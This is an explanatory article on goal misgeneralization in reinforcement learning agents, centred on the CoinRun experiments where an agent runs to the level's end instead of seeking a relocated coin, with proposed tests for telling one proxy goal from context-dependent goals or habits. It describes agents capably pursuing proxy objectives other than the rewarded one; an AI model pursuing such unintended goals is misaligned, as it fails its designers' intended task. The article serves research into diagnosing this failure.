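# Do misgeneralizing reinforcement learning agents pursue the same proxy goal across many distribution shifts?

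## What is goal misgeneralization, and how is it usually demonstrated?

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained system meets conditions that differ from those of its training and keeps its skills, but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. It has been studied mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error. The usual example comes from a video game. During training, the agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that always lay at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the far right. Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported this result and three similar ones in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and described them as the first empirical demonstrations of the problem. They took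 the term from Shah, Varma and colleagues, whose *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) contains further examples.

### How the agent learns

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent interacts with an environment, which here is the game. At every time step, the agent observes the state of the game, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick actions. Buffet, Pietquin and Weng (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as learning a good policy by trial and error from observations and numeric reward.

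The game with the coin is CoinRun, a deliberately simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018). A character starts at the far left, and a single coin lies at the far right. Between them are obstacles, some moving, that kill the character on contact. The coin is the only source of reward. An episode (one play of a level) ends when the character reaches the coin, dies, or runs out of its 1,000 time steps. In the later version that Langosco and colleagues used, the coin gives a reward of 10, and the agent sees the game only as small images and is not told that the coin is the goal.

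Training tries to make the agent's return as large as possible. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Langosco and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a coin 50 steps away is worth about 9.5 and a coin 500 steps away about 6.1. An agent therefore does better if it survives to reach the coin, and slightly better if it also gets there quickly.

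All four demonstrations use the same training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO as used here is an actor-critic method, meaning that training shapes two things at once. The actor is the policy. The critic is a learned estimate of value: given an image of the game, it outputs the return that the agent can expect from there. Training then runs in a loop:

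1. The actor plays for a fixed number of steps.
2. For each action, the algorithm compares what followed with what the critic had predicted. The difference, called the advantage, is positive if things went better than expected.
3. The algorithm makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits the size of each change. With the usual setting, there is nothing further to gain in that round from making a good action more than 20% likelier than it was.
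4. The algorithm corrects the critic towards the returns that the agent actually obtained, and the loop starts again.

Early in CoinRun training, the character occasionally reaches a coin by chance. The critic's estimate then rises for the images that came shortly before, and the actions that led there become more likely. But those images contain the coin, the wall behind it and the right-hand end of the level. Training doesn't distinguish between these features, because the agent gets the reward whichever one the network has learned to respond to.

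Once training stops, the network's weights no longer change, so an agent that runs past a coin is not corrected. The actor alone chooses the actions, but researchers can still examine the critic for further evidence of what the network has learned. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the actor and critic had learned different proxies.

### Varied levels and the zero-shot protocol

A level is one generated instance of a game. CoinRun builds each level from a seed, a number that fixes every random choice in the level, so researchers can produce as many as they like. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended this approach to Procgen, a suite of 16 such games, to stop agents from succeeding by memorizing levels. In one experiment, agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels became competent at the first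 several, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the order, because they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels generalized better, but they still needed as many as 10,000 training levels to play unfamiliar levels as well as familiar ones.

Researchers measure this with a zero-shot protocol. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it strictly as testing the agent on levels it did not train on, with no extra training in them and no data from them. The test levels may still come from the same distribution as the training levels, meaning the same generator with the same settings, as in Procgen's standard test. Researchers can also change the generator so that the test levels differ systematically from anything in training. This is a distribution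 shift, and goal misgeneralization shows up under such shifts.

Procgen's CoinRun generator varies the platforms, crates, obstacles and artwork, but always puts the coin on the right side of the level. An agent can therefore train on 100,000 different levels, as Langosco and colleagues' agents did, and never see one where running to the right end is a mistake.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls the missing kind of level a distinguishing level. The intended objective is the reward that the designers trained on, and a proxy is anything else that went along with reward in training. A level is non-distinguishing if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended objective, and distinguishing if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended objective. (The formal definition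 adds a constant for how far short.) Ordinary CoinRun levels do not distinguish "reach the right end" from "get the coin", but a level with the coin on a high ledge halfway along does. Moving the coin is not always enough, because if every route to the right end runs through the coin, an agent with either objective will collect it.

### Telling goal failure from other failures

In goal misgeneralization, as Langosco and colleagues define it, an agent earns low reward after a distribution shift because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward from the one it was trained on. They call this apparent reward the behavioural objective. The word "appears" matters because the definition concerns behaviour. Shah and colleagues state that their own version does not require the network to represent a goal or want to pursue one.

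The formal definition compares how probable the agent's path through a level is under two explanations. In the first, the path comes from an agent pursuing some reward function, and the probability is averaged over many possible reward functions. In the second, the path comes from a "device", a fixed rule that maps observations to actions, and the probability is averaged over many possible rules. Goal misgeneralization requires that the path be more probable under the first explanation, on average, while reward is low. Langosco and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid. They calculated a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that led reliably to the place where the goal used to be. For paths that wandered at random until they happened on a memorized route, the probability was about 0.07.

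That is only partly reassuring about the definition. The researchers scripted these paths, so the exercise provides no evidence about trained networks. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments. In the video games they rely on judgement instead, proposing a plausible behavioural objective and observing whether the agent's behaviour fits it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also notes that the definition sets no formal threshold for "low reward". This hardly matters in CoinRun, but it could matter more where an agent pursues a proxy and still collects much of the available reward.

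Goal misgeneralization differs from capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything effective. Shah and colleagues show both failures in a single agent. It had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, and in training it could learn the order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles and followed the bot. It lost more reward than it would have by standing still, although its observations included the reward. Unlike Langosco and colleagues, Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended objective in the new setting. Otherwise they class the case as a capability failure, even if the behaviour looks purposeful.

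Capability failures and goal misgeneralization may call for different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a learned model of its surroundings. A more accurate model should reduce capability failures, but if the agent has learned the wrong standard for judging outcomes, it will also help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently.

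Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly specified reward. If CoinRun had rewarded the agent for distance travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have scored well, and the reward would have been at fault. The actual experiment rewarded the agent for getting the coin in both training and testing, so the agent that ran past it scored poorly. The reward function was correct, but the training levels did not distinguish the objective it rewarded from other objectives.

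### When a proxy can take hold

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. First, training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. Otherwise the agent tends to memorize sequences of actions that stop working after a shift, which is a capability failure. Second, a proxy must correlate with the intended objective during training but not after the shift. They consider both conditions easy to meet, because almost any realistic task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies.

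Neither condition guarantees the failure. If the coin and the right end always occur together, an agent could learn to seek either. Which one it learns depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their built-in tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training equally well. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to have an advantage here because they are often easier to learn, for either of two reasons:

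- A proxy may rely on simpler features, or on features that the network favours anyway. A direction of travel may be easier to pick up than the look of a small object.
- A proxy may be denser, which means that the agent meets it more often than it meets the true reward. An agent that needs keys to open chests, and earns reward only for the chests, comes across keys along the way.

Goal misgeneralization has been compared with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced humans who care about food and love. It is plausible that agents learn a proxy goal because it is easier to learn than the intended one. But in CoinRun, the main evidence that "go right" is easier to learn than "get the coin" is that the agent learned it, so ease of learning explains the outcome only if someone can measure it separately.

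### The four demonstrations

In CoinRun, the agent trains with the coin at the right end of every level, then faces levels with the coin at a random accessible spot. In the first maze experiment, a mouse trains with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then faces mazes with the cheese placed at random. In the second, the agent trains to reach a yellow diagonal line, then must choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually chooses the gem, which is a failure only if the designers cared more about shape than colour. In keys and chests, the agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest it opens uses up a key. It trains in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then faces mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

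Each main result rests on one kind of change: the position of the coin, the position of the cheese, the pairing of colour with shape, or the ratio of keys to chests. A single change can show that the agent is not reliably pursuing the intended objective, but it is much weaker evidence about what the agent pursues instead, because several candidates usually predict the same behaviour. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level might be moving right, or it might be heading for the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge this and consider it enough for their purposes that a plausible proxy exists, though for CoinRun they also tested these two candidates against each other. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments unlike those it was trained in.

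The first question is whether the proxy that fits an agent's behaviour after one change still fits after a different change, or after several at once. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in CoinRun by placing the coin at a random position in just 2% of the training levels. The second question is what this result implies about the objective that the agent had acquired without those levels.

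## What would show that an agent pursues one proxy across many shifts?

An agent that runs past a coin to the end of a level may have learned a single proxy objective that it pursues everywhere. It may instead have learned several and pursue different ones depending on the situation, or it may have no objective, only habits that worked in training. All three could produce the same run past the coin, but they would lead to different behavior once researchers change more than one thing.

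### One objective, several objectives, or habits

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) discusses networks that acquire an objective of their own during training. Hubinger explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the paper defines an optimizer by its internal process, a search according to some objective. If a network judges its options by the same objective in every environment, a new environment changes only how the agent pursues that objective. That the objective stays the same is an extra assumption, since a network could in principle search according to different objectives at different times. Goal misgeneralization also doesn't require an internal search, and Langosco and colleagues say explicitly that their experiments do not demonstrate one.

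The idea that an agent has several objectives is closest to shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values. According to *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, where Turner was a postdoc, they regard values as influences on decisions ("shards") that are formed by earlier rewards and activated by particular contexts. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit the friend. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* points out that the same might apply to AI systems, because developers often train them by reinforcement learning too. A maze agent of this kind might capably head for the corner in some mazes and for the cheese in others.

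*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) studied habits in agents trained in a small T-shaped maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it earns +1 for reaching the goal of that colour and −1 for reaching the other. The signal appears only once, but a well-trained agent doesn't have to remember it. The agent goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one, so it can soon choose the goal from its location alone. To test for this, the researchers added a patch of ice that makes the agent slip from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO did well in the icy maze early in training, then got worse as they settled on a fixed route.

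Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own policy creates the misleading correlation. In CoinRun, the designers created it by always putting the coin at the end. The same pattern appeared in two other small mazes. More varied experience helped. DQN, a different algorithm that learns from stored experience, kept its performance on the ice when the store held 100,000 steps but lost some of it when the store held 10,000. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's actions with random ones also prevented the decline in the T-shaped maze, although random actions were not enough in one of the other mazes. Suau and colleagues leave open how common the problem is in realistic settings, though a follow-up, *Breaking Habits* (2025), cites five earlier studies that reported evidence of it. An agent that trains on 100,000 different CoinRun levels takes more varied paths than one that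 trains in a single maze, so it is probably less prone to policy confounding, though not immune.

The predictions differ as follows:

| Hypothesis | One feature changes | Several features change |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy objective | The agent pursues the proxy, wherever it now is | The same proxy still predicts what the agent does, provided its skills survive |
| Context-dependent goals | The agent capably pursues some proxy | The best-fitting proxy changes, and the same features produce the same change each time |
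| Habits | The agent looks purposeful while familiar cues remain | The agent follows the cues, and gets stuck or ends up somewhere pointless when they are missing or conflict |

The categories in the table can be hard to tell apart. A habit can look like a goal. If the ice moves an agent onto the purple path and it follows its usual rule for that location, it will travel efficiently to the purple goal even after seeing a green signal. An agent can also behave differently in different contexts while pursuing one objective. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a post about which goals agents tend to learn, describes an agent rewarded for chopping trees that regrow faster when more of them are standing. At first it chops whatever it finds. Later it chops only when more than six trees remain, which is roughly what an agent should do if it wants as many trees as possible in the long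 run.

The same post describes an agent that collects apples for points and shields for protection against monsters. The goals "collect shields and apples" and "collect shields while there are monsters, and collect apples" would work about equally well in training, where there are always monsters. In a longer test the monsters eventually disappear, and the agent still collects far more shields than it needs. This fits the first goal better than the second.

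Any set of context-dependent goals can be written as one objective with enough conditions, such as "reach the cheese if the maze is small, and the corner otherwise". Asking whether an agent has one proxy therefore only makes sense relative to a list of fairly simple candidates, which researchers need to choose before they look at the results.

### The agents-and-devices test

The formal definition that Langosco and colleagues use rests on a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, devised. For a path $\tau$, the two averages it compares are:

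$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} \eta(R)\, p(\tau \mid R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} \eta(d)\, p(\tau \mid d)$$

On the left is the agent mixture, in which $\eta(R)$ is the prior probability of a reward function $R$, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that something pursuing $R$ would take this path. On the right is the device mixture, which does the same for fixed rules $d$. If agents and devices are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the path came from an agent is

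$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}$$

In the grid where Langosco and colleagues tried this on scripted paths, the possible goals were the squares that the agent could reach, all equally likely. An agent pursuing a goal took a best step towards it most of the time and a wrong step with some probability $\varepsilon$, and the calculation averaged over all values of $\varepsilon$. A device saw only what kind of square was in front of it. The results were:

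| Type of path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders until it meets a memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

Lower numbers in the middle columns mean a more probable path. The gap of about 16 for the misgeneralizing policy means that the agent mixture made its paths roughly eight million times more probable than the device mixture did. But the robust policy gets the same 0.9999, so this number shows only that the path looks purposeful. To find out which purpose fits, one uses Bayes' rule to calculate a posterior, the probability of each objective given the path:

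$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\, \eta(R)$$

This calculation can give different answers in different environments. Suppose an agent runs to the corner in mazes with one layout and to an exit in mazes with another, and ignores the cheese in both. The posterior will favour the corner in the first case and the exit in the second. The agent looks purposeful and earns little reward in both cases, so both count as goal misgeneralization, even though no single proxy explains its behaviour.

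A test that allows only one goal per path can misclassify an agent that changes goals partway. Orseau and colleagues scripted a path that first heads for a magenta balloon and then turns away to a green one. When their agent mixture allowed only one goal per path, its negative log probability (lower is better) was 92.1, against 64.5 for devices, so the path looked like a device's. When they allowed occasional switches between goals, the figure for agents fell to 30.3, and the path looked strongly like an agent's. Langosco and colleagues left switching out of their version of the test, so it could misclassify an agent with context-dependent goals as one that has lost its skills.

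The test also doesn't show how a network works internally. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which can play well without searching ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights. A network can therefore score high without containing any search or represented goal. The test can rule out simple habits, such as turning whenever there is a wall ahead, because a short rule describes those better than any goal does, but it can't rule out a large, well-organized set of habits.

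The calculation is feasible in the grid because there are at most 400 possible goals and the shortest path to each is easy to find. CoinRun agents see images, and there is no obvious way to list every possible reward function on images, let alone choose a sensible prior over them. Researchers could train a network on each candidate objective to estimate how an agent with that objective would behave, but Langosco and colleagues report about 30 hours of GPU time per training run, so a hundred candidates would take about 3,000 hours. Even then, calculating the exact probabilities would be intractable. Researchers can instead compare a short list of candidates.

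### Why one informative shift is not enough

An invented example shows how much evidence such a comparison needs. Suppose there are two candidate proxies, A and B, equally likely beforehand. A might be "move right" and B "move to the wall". Researchers run the agent under two shifts:

- Under shift 1, both proxies lead to the same behaviour. What the agent does has a probability of 0.9 under either.
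- Under shift 2, they lead to different behaviour. What the agent does has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.05 under B.

Now compare two explanations. In the first, the agent has one shared proxy for both shifts, either A or B. In the second, it has a separate proxy for each shift, as if someone had tossed a coin each time. The probabilities of the observed behaviour are:

$$\text{Shared: } \tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.9) + \tfrac12(0.9 \times 0.05) = 0.4275$$

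$$\text{Separate: } \tfrac12(0.9 + 0.9) \times \tfrac12(0.9 + 0.05) = 0.4275$$

The two explanations do equally well. If there is a shared proxy, it is A with a probability of about 95%, so shift 2 has identified the proxy. But the data contain no evidence that there is a shared proxy, because shift 1 would have turned out the same with either one. A third shift that separates A from B changes this:

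| Result of the third shift | Shared proxy | Separate proxies | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits A (0.9 against 0.05) | 0.3656 | 0.2031 | 1.8 to 1 for a shared proxy |
| Fits B (0.05 against 0.9) | 0.0405 | 0.2031 | 5 to 1 for separate proxies |

One discriminating shift can identify a proxy, but testing whether the proxy is constant takes at least two. An exception is also stronger evidence than a confirmation. With these numbers, each further shift that fits A slightly less than doubles the odds in favour of a shared proxy, because separate proxies would have produced the same result about half the time. Five discriminating shifts that all fit A would give odds of about 12 to 1.

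The "separate proxies" explanation is a weak rival here because it doesn't specify when the agent will pursue which proxy. Suppose the wall was missing only in the third shift, and someone had predicted before that shift that the agent would switch to B whenever the wall was missing. If the result then fitted B, the data would have a probability of 0.729 under this explanation, 18 times their probability under the shared proxy. That advantage counts only if the prediction was made before the result, since anyone can afterwards find a feature that separates the exceptions from the rest.

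The example leaves out habits. If the agent's behaviour were improbable under both A and B, comparing a shared proxy with separate ones would be pointless, and researchers would need to consider other goals, or the possibility that the agent has none.

### Changing several features at once

The obvious way to look for such exceptions is to test every combination of the features researchers can change, which is called a factorial design. With $n$ features that each take two values, there are $2^n$ conditions, so four features give 16 and ten give 1,024. For CoinRun, four such features might be whether the coin is at the end, whether there is an end wall, whether the agent starts at the left edge, and whether the level runs from left to right. The last two, suggested in the post on goal misgeneralization, would separate "always travel to the right" from "go to the end of the level".

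Changing one feature at a time requires far fewer conditions (only five for four features, including the original), but it misses interactions. For example, an agent might head for the end wall if it can see one, and otherwise for the coin. It will go to the end of the level if researchers move only the coin, because the wall is still there, and also if they remove only the wall, because the coin is still there. Both results fit the goal "go to the end of the level". Researchers can tell that the agent has two goals only if they make both changes, because it then goes to the coin instead of the end.

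Some combinations are not worth testing, either because every candidate implies the same behavior or because the level may be impossible to finish. Running a trained agent is fairly easy, so most of the work is figuring out in advance what behavior each candidate implies in each condition. A researcher who can test only some of the conditions should choose those in which the implied behaviors differ most, and include some with two or more changes.

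Every condition also needs a check that the agent still has its skills, because an agent that falls into a pit in a mirrored level has not revealed anything about its goals. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues count goal misgeneralization only when the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level, which it can't do without avoiding the obstacles. But this measure works for only one proxy, since it would not count an agent that skilfully went somewhere else. A more general check would measure things that any goal requires, such as how often the agent survives obstacles, and compare the results with those of an agent trained in the new conditions to confirm that the level is playable. If skills decline in some conditions, a worse fit between the proxy and the agent's behaviour there is weak evidence for a change of goal.

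### Making the agent pay for a proxy

Factorial tests show where an agent goes, but the agent might only be passing through on its way somewhere else. A detour test addresses this by offering several things that accompanied reward in training, placed so that the agent must leave its path to one to reach another. If the agent makes the detour, and it has goals at all, it must value the thing to some extent. If it never makes even a very short detour, it probably doesn't value that thing. Researchers can vary the distances to measure how far the agent will go for each. They could find that it values only the coin, a few proxies, or nearly everything that preceded reward in training.

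The more value an agent gives up by making a detour, the more the detour reveals about its preferences. If the agent chooses as though it discounts future reward at the CoinRun rate, a 50-step delay reduces the value of the coin by only about 5%. An agent that makes a 50-step detour to a gem just before reaching a coin might therefore value the gem at only a twentieth of the coin. Detours are therefore useful for detecting weak preferences but poor for ranking strong ones. Ending the episode when the agent reaches either object is a better way to rank them, because the agent has to give one up. The choice between cheese and corner in the maze experiments is a version of this.

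Distances also help to distinguish context-dependent goals from one objective with several parts. An agent that always values the corner slightly more than the cheese will still go to the cheese when the cheese is much closer. Its objective stays the same, so a fixed ratio between the values of the corner and the cheese should predict every choice. If that ratio changes when researchers change the colour of the walls, the agent's goals depend on context. A habit such as "turn towards anything yellow" could also cause a detour, so researchers should vary how the object looks and whether the agent can see it from where the detour begins.

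### What it takes to pursue one goal well everywhere

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain assumptions, an agent that pursues the same proxy well across a very wide range of shifts must have learned how its environment works.

A causal model represents the environment with variables, arrows from causes to effects, and the probability of each variable given its direct causes. A utility function scores the outcomes. The shifts are local interventions, which change a variable's value without reference to any other variable, such as by moving an object a fixed distance. The shifts also include mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$. An agent's regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

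By the theorem, if an agent has zero regret under every mixture of local interventions, its choices are enough to reconstruct the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that affect utility. If its regret is small but not zero, they give an approximate model, whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. The proof relies on tipping points. If the best choice is "left" under one intervention and "right" under another, then as the proportions in a mixture of the two gradually change, the best choice flips at some proportion. That proportion depends on the probabilities in the environment, so each tipping point gives information about them, and enough tipping points determine them all.

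The utility function can be almost anything, including a proxy. An agent that pursued the corner with low regret under all these shifts would need to have learned about everything that affects getting there, so a few habits would not be enough. In the T-shaped maze, for example, agents that relied on their location failed once something broke the link between location and signal. But the theorem concerns the information in the policy, not how the network stores it, so a huge set of reactive rules would qualify if it covered every shift.

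It also provides no evidence that an agent's goal stays the same, because it assumes a fixed utility function. Richens and Everitt further prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables. An agent with context-dependent goals could therefore use one model for all of them, and finding a good model in a network would not show which goals the agent uses it for.

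The other assumptions matter for the experiments on video games:

- The agent's decision does not affect the parts of the environment that determine utility. This is true of labelling images, but not of CoinRun, where each move changes what the agent faces next. Richens and Everitt expect that they could drop this assumption, which mainly simplifies the proofs.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If moving right were best under every shift, an agent could succeed without learning anything about its surroundings.
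- The agent does well under all mixtures of local interventions on all the variables. Experiments test far fewer shifts. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set would still require some causal knowledge, but less of it.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred. This makes its task easier, so whatever knowledge it needs here it also needs when nobody tells it.

A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), considers agents that can carry out many different tasks rather than agents that cope with many shifts. It shows that competence alone is limited evidence of what an agent has learned, because an agent that cares only about the immediate outcome of each action can behave optimally without having learned how likely its actions are to lead from one state to another.

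## Does the CoinRun agent pursue one proxy when more than the coin changes?

Few CoinRun experiments change anything besides the coin's position. In the most informative one, researchers also made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran straight through it. That fits the proxy "move right" better than "reach the wall". But no published test appears to use levels that run from right to left, where the two proxies would lead the agent in opposite directions.

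### What the agent does when only the coin moves

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level, as did agents trained from other seeds. Their network processes one image at a time and has no memory, so it keeps no record of a coin once the coin is off the screen.

An agent that ignores the coin can still collect it often, because the coin may lie on the way to the end of the level. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained their own agent on the same number of levels for the same number of steps. It collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. An untrained policy that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected it in 55.50%.

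Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better than the simple policy because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck. The gap of 3.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance if the simple policy also played 50,000 levels, because the standard error of the difference would then be about 0.3 points. But the trained agent differs from the simple policy in many ways, and a slight attraction to the coin could also have contributed.

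Individual levels provide some further evidence. In one, the agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, although the coin was in full view behind the agent. An agent that strongly valued the coin would probably have turned back. However, the researchers picked this level as an illustration, and the agent was the baseline for their own method, which trains further on unlabelled test levels.

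*What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) shows why scores like these need a reference policy. On unfamiliar CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place at the end, an agent acting at random scored an average of 3.28 out of 10, so it reached the coin about a third of the time. (These levels came from an easier setting than the one in the original experiment.) Trained networks scored 5.72 when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but the same networks scored 3.57 when they always took the most probable action. They had trained for 8 million steps, against 200 million in the coin experiments, so the difference may be smaller for a well-trained agent. Still, a fair comparison between an agent that sees the coin and one that doesn't should use the same rule for picking actions.

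### Does the coin keep some pull?

Langosco and colleagues used a more relevant baseline than random actions. They calculated how often a policy that treated the coin as invisible would miss it and reach the end. An agent unaffected by the coin should match this baseline, but even the agent trained only with the coin at the end had a lower rate of goal misgeneralization.

The obvious explanation is that the coin still attracts the agent a little. There is another one, because a test level can end in three ways: the agent gets the coin, reaches the end without it, or does neither because it dies or gets stuck. Only reaching the end without the coin counts as goal misgeneralization. Here is an invented example:

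| Policy | Gets the coin | Reaches the end without it | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin invisible | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Coin visible and attractive | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| Coin visible and confusing | 40% | 45% | 15% |

Goal misgeneralization could fall because the coin attracts the agent, or because a coin in an unfamiliar place confuses it and makes it play worse. Both effects could lower the rate by the same amount, but only attraction would make the agent collect more coins. Langosco and colleagues measured capability failures on the training levels rather than the test levels, so we can't tell from their published rates which explanation is right.

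Shah and colleagues measured the reward, which depends only on whether the agent gets the coin. They replicated the experiment with a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory. They drew the training levels from a pool of almost 100 million and averaged the results over 10 seeds, with 1,000 test episodes each. When they placed the coin in the middle of the level, the agent typically ignored it and reached the end. When they made the coin invisible, the agent earned nearly the same reward as before, so it was apparently collecting coins by accident.

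This is good evidence that the coin had little influence on their agents' behavior. These agents had a memory, so it is also less likely that agents leave the coin behind merely because they lack one. Shah and colleagues describe their published videos as cherry-picked, but the averages do not depend on those videos.

The two experiments do not strictly contradict each other, because they used different networks and measured different outcomes. The coin may also affect the agent only when it is very close. In training, the agent's last few moves always brought it to a coin just ahead, so it might have learned to jump onto nearby coins without learning to seek out distant ones. This could lead it to collect a few more coins, but such a small increase would be hard to see in an average reward.

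A better test would have one trained agent play the same levels twice, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible, and count all three outcomes. Researchers could then compare coins just off the agent's usual path with coins that require a longer detour. If making the coin visible changes the outcomes only for the closest coins, the agent is more likely to have a habit than a goal of collecting coins.

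### The permeable wall

Even if the coin doesn't influence the agent, several proxies fit the agent's behaviour when only the coin moves. The agent might be trying to move right, reach the wall, or reach the place where the coin used to be. In ordinary levels, all three goals lead to the same spot.

To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The wall was still there to see, and the coin was no longer in its usual place, so this test changed two features of the training levels at once. The candidates predict the following:

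| Proxy | Coin moved, solid wall | Coin moved, permeable wall |
|---|---|---|
| Move right | Runs to the end and pushes against the wall | Passes through the wall and keeps going |
| Reach the wall | Runs to the end and stays at the wall | Stays at the wall or comes back to it |
| Reach the coin's usual place | Runs to the end and stays in front of the wall | Stays in front of the wall or comes back |

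The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and continued to the right. If the episodes are independent, the true rate of this behavior is above about 97%, with 95% confidence. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the policy pursues "move right".

The agent's behavior beyond the wall is harder to interpret than the count suggests. In training, the episode ended as soon as the agent got the coin, so it never had to do anything after reaching the end. If its goal was only to touch the wall, it achieved that on the way through, and training never taught it to stay there. The agent may also keep pressing right in unfamiliar surroundings out of habit, because that had worked in almost every training level. The test is therefore strong evidence against a goal of staying at the wall, but weaker evidence for a goal of moving right.

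It is also the only one of these tests that distinguishes moving right from reaching the wall. The calculation with proxies A and B showed that one such test can identify the better proxy, but at least two are needed to find out whether the agent pursues it consistently.

### The actor and the critic disagree

The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, seems to have learned something different. Langosco and colleagues compared its estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. If the critic had learned that coins bring reward, the coin should have raised the average estimate. An average can still hide opposite effects, for example if a coin ahead of the agent raised the estimate and a coin behind lowered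 it.

The researchers also calculated how strongly each pixel influenced the critic, and the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin. These influence maps are less reliable than the comparison of images, because in some of them a deadly buzzsaw appears to raise the expected reward. Langosco and colleagues therefore looked only at the size of each influence, and they concede that the coin might still matter somewhat.

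In a typical episode with a permeable wall, the critic's estimate peaked at around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent kept going anyway. The size of the conflict is easiest to see in the simplest form of the advantage, which compares one step's outcome with the critic's estimate $V$:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the estimate is 9 in front of the wall and 6 behind it (these numbers are invented). The step through the wall earns no reward, so

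$$\delta_t = 0 + 0.999 \times 6 - 9 \approx -3$$

If training were still going on, this negative value would make the agent less likely to take the step in future. Because training has ended, the value has no such effect during the test.

Langosco and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different inductive biases in the actor and the critic, which share most of their image processing but have separate outputs. A plausible reason is that the two need different information. The critic has to detect when the agent is near the coin, because the expected return is higher there, and the wall is a reliable sign that the coin is close. The actor can press right almost everywhere and mainly needs to recognize obstacles, so it can do well in training without using the wall as a cue.

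This makes "the agent's proxy" ambiguous. The behavioural objective depends on what the agent does, and in this agent only the actor chooses actions, so "move right" is the better description. But a different program could use the same critic to look a few steps ahead and pick the move with the highest estimated value, and it would probably stop at the wall. The same training run would then have produced two behavioural objectives, depending on which part of the network chose the actions.

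The critic also may not have a goal at all. It predicts reward, and in training it was right to predict reward near the wall, so its mistake in the new levels resembles a false belief more than a preference. The peak in its predictions also doesn't show whether the critic responds to the wall or to the coin's usual place, since the two are next to each other.

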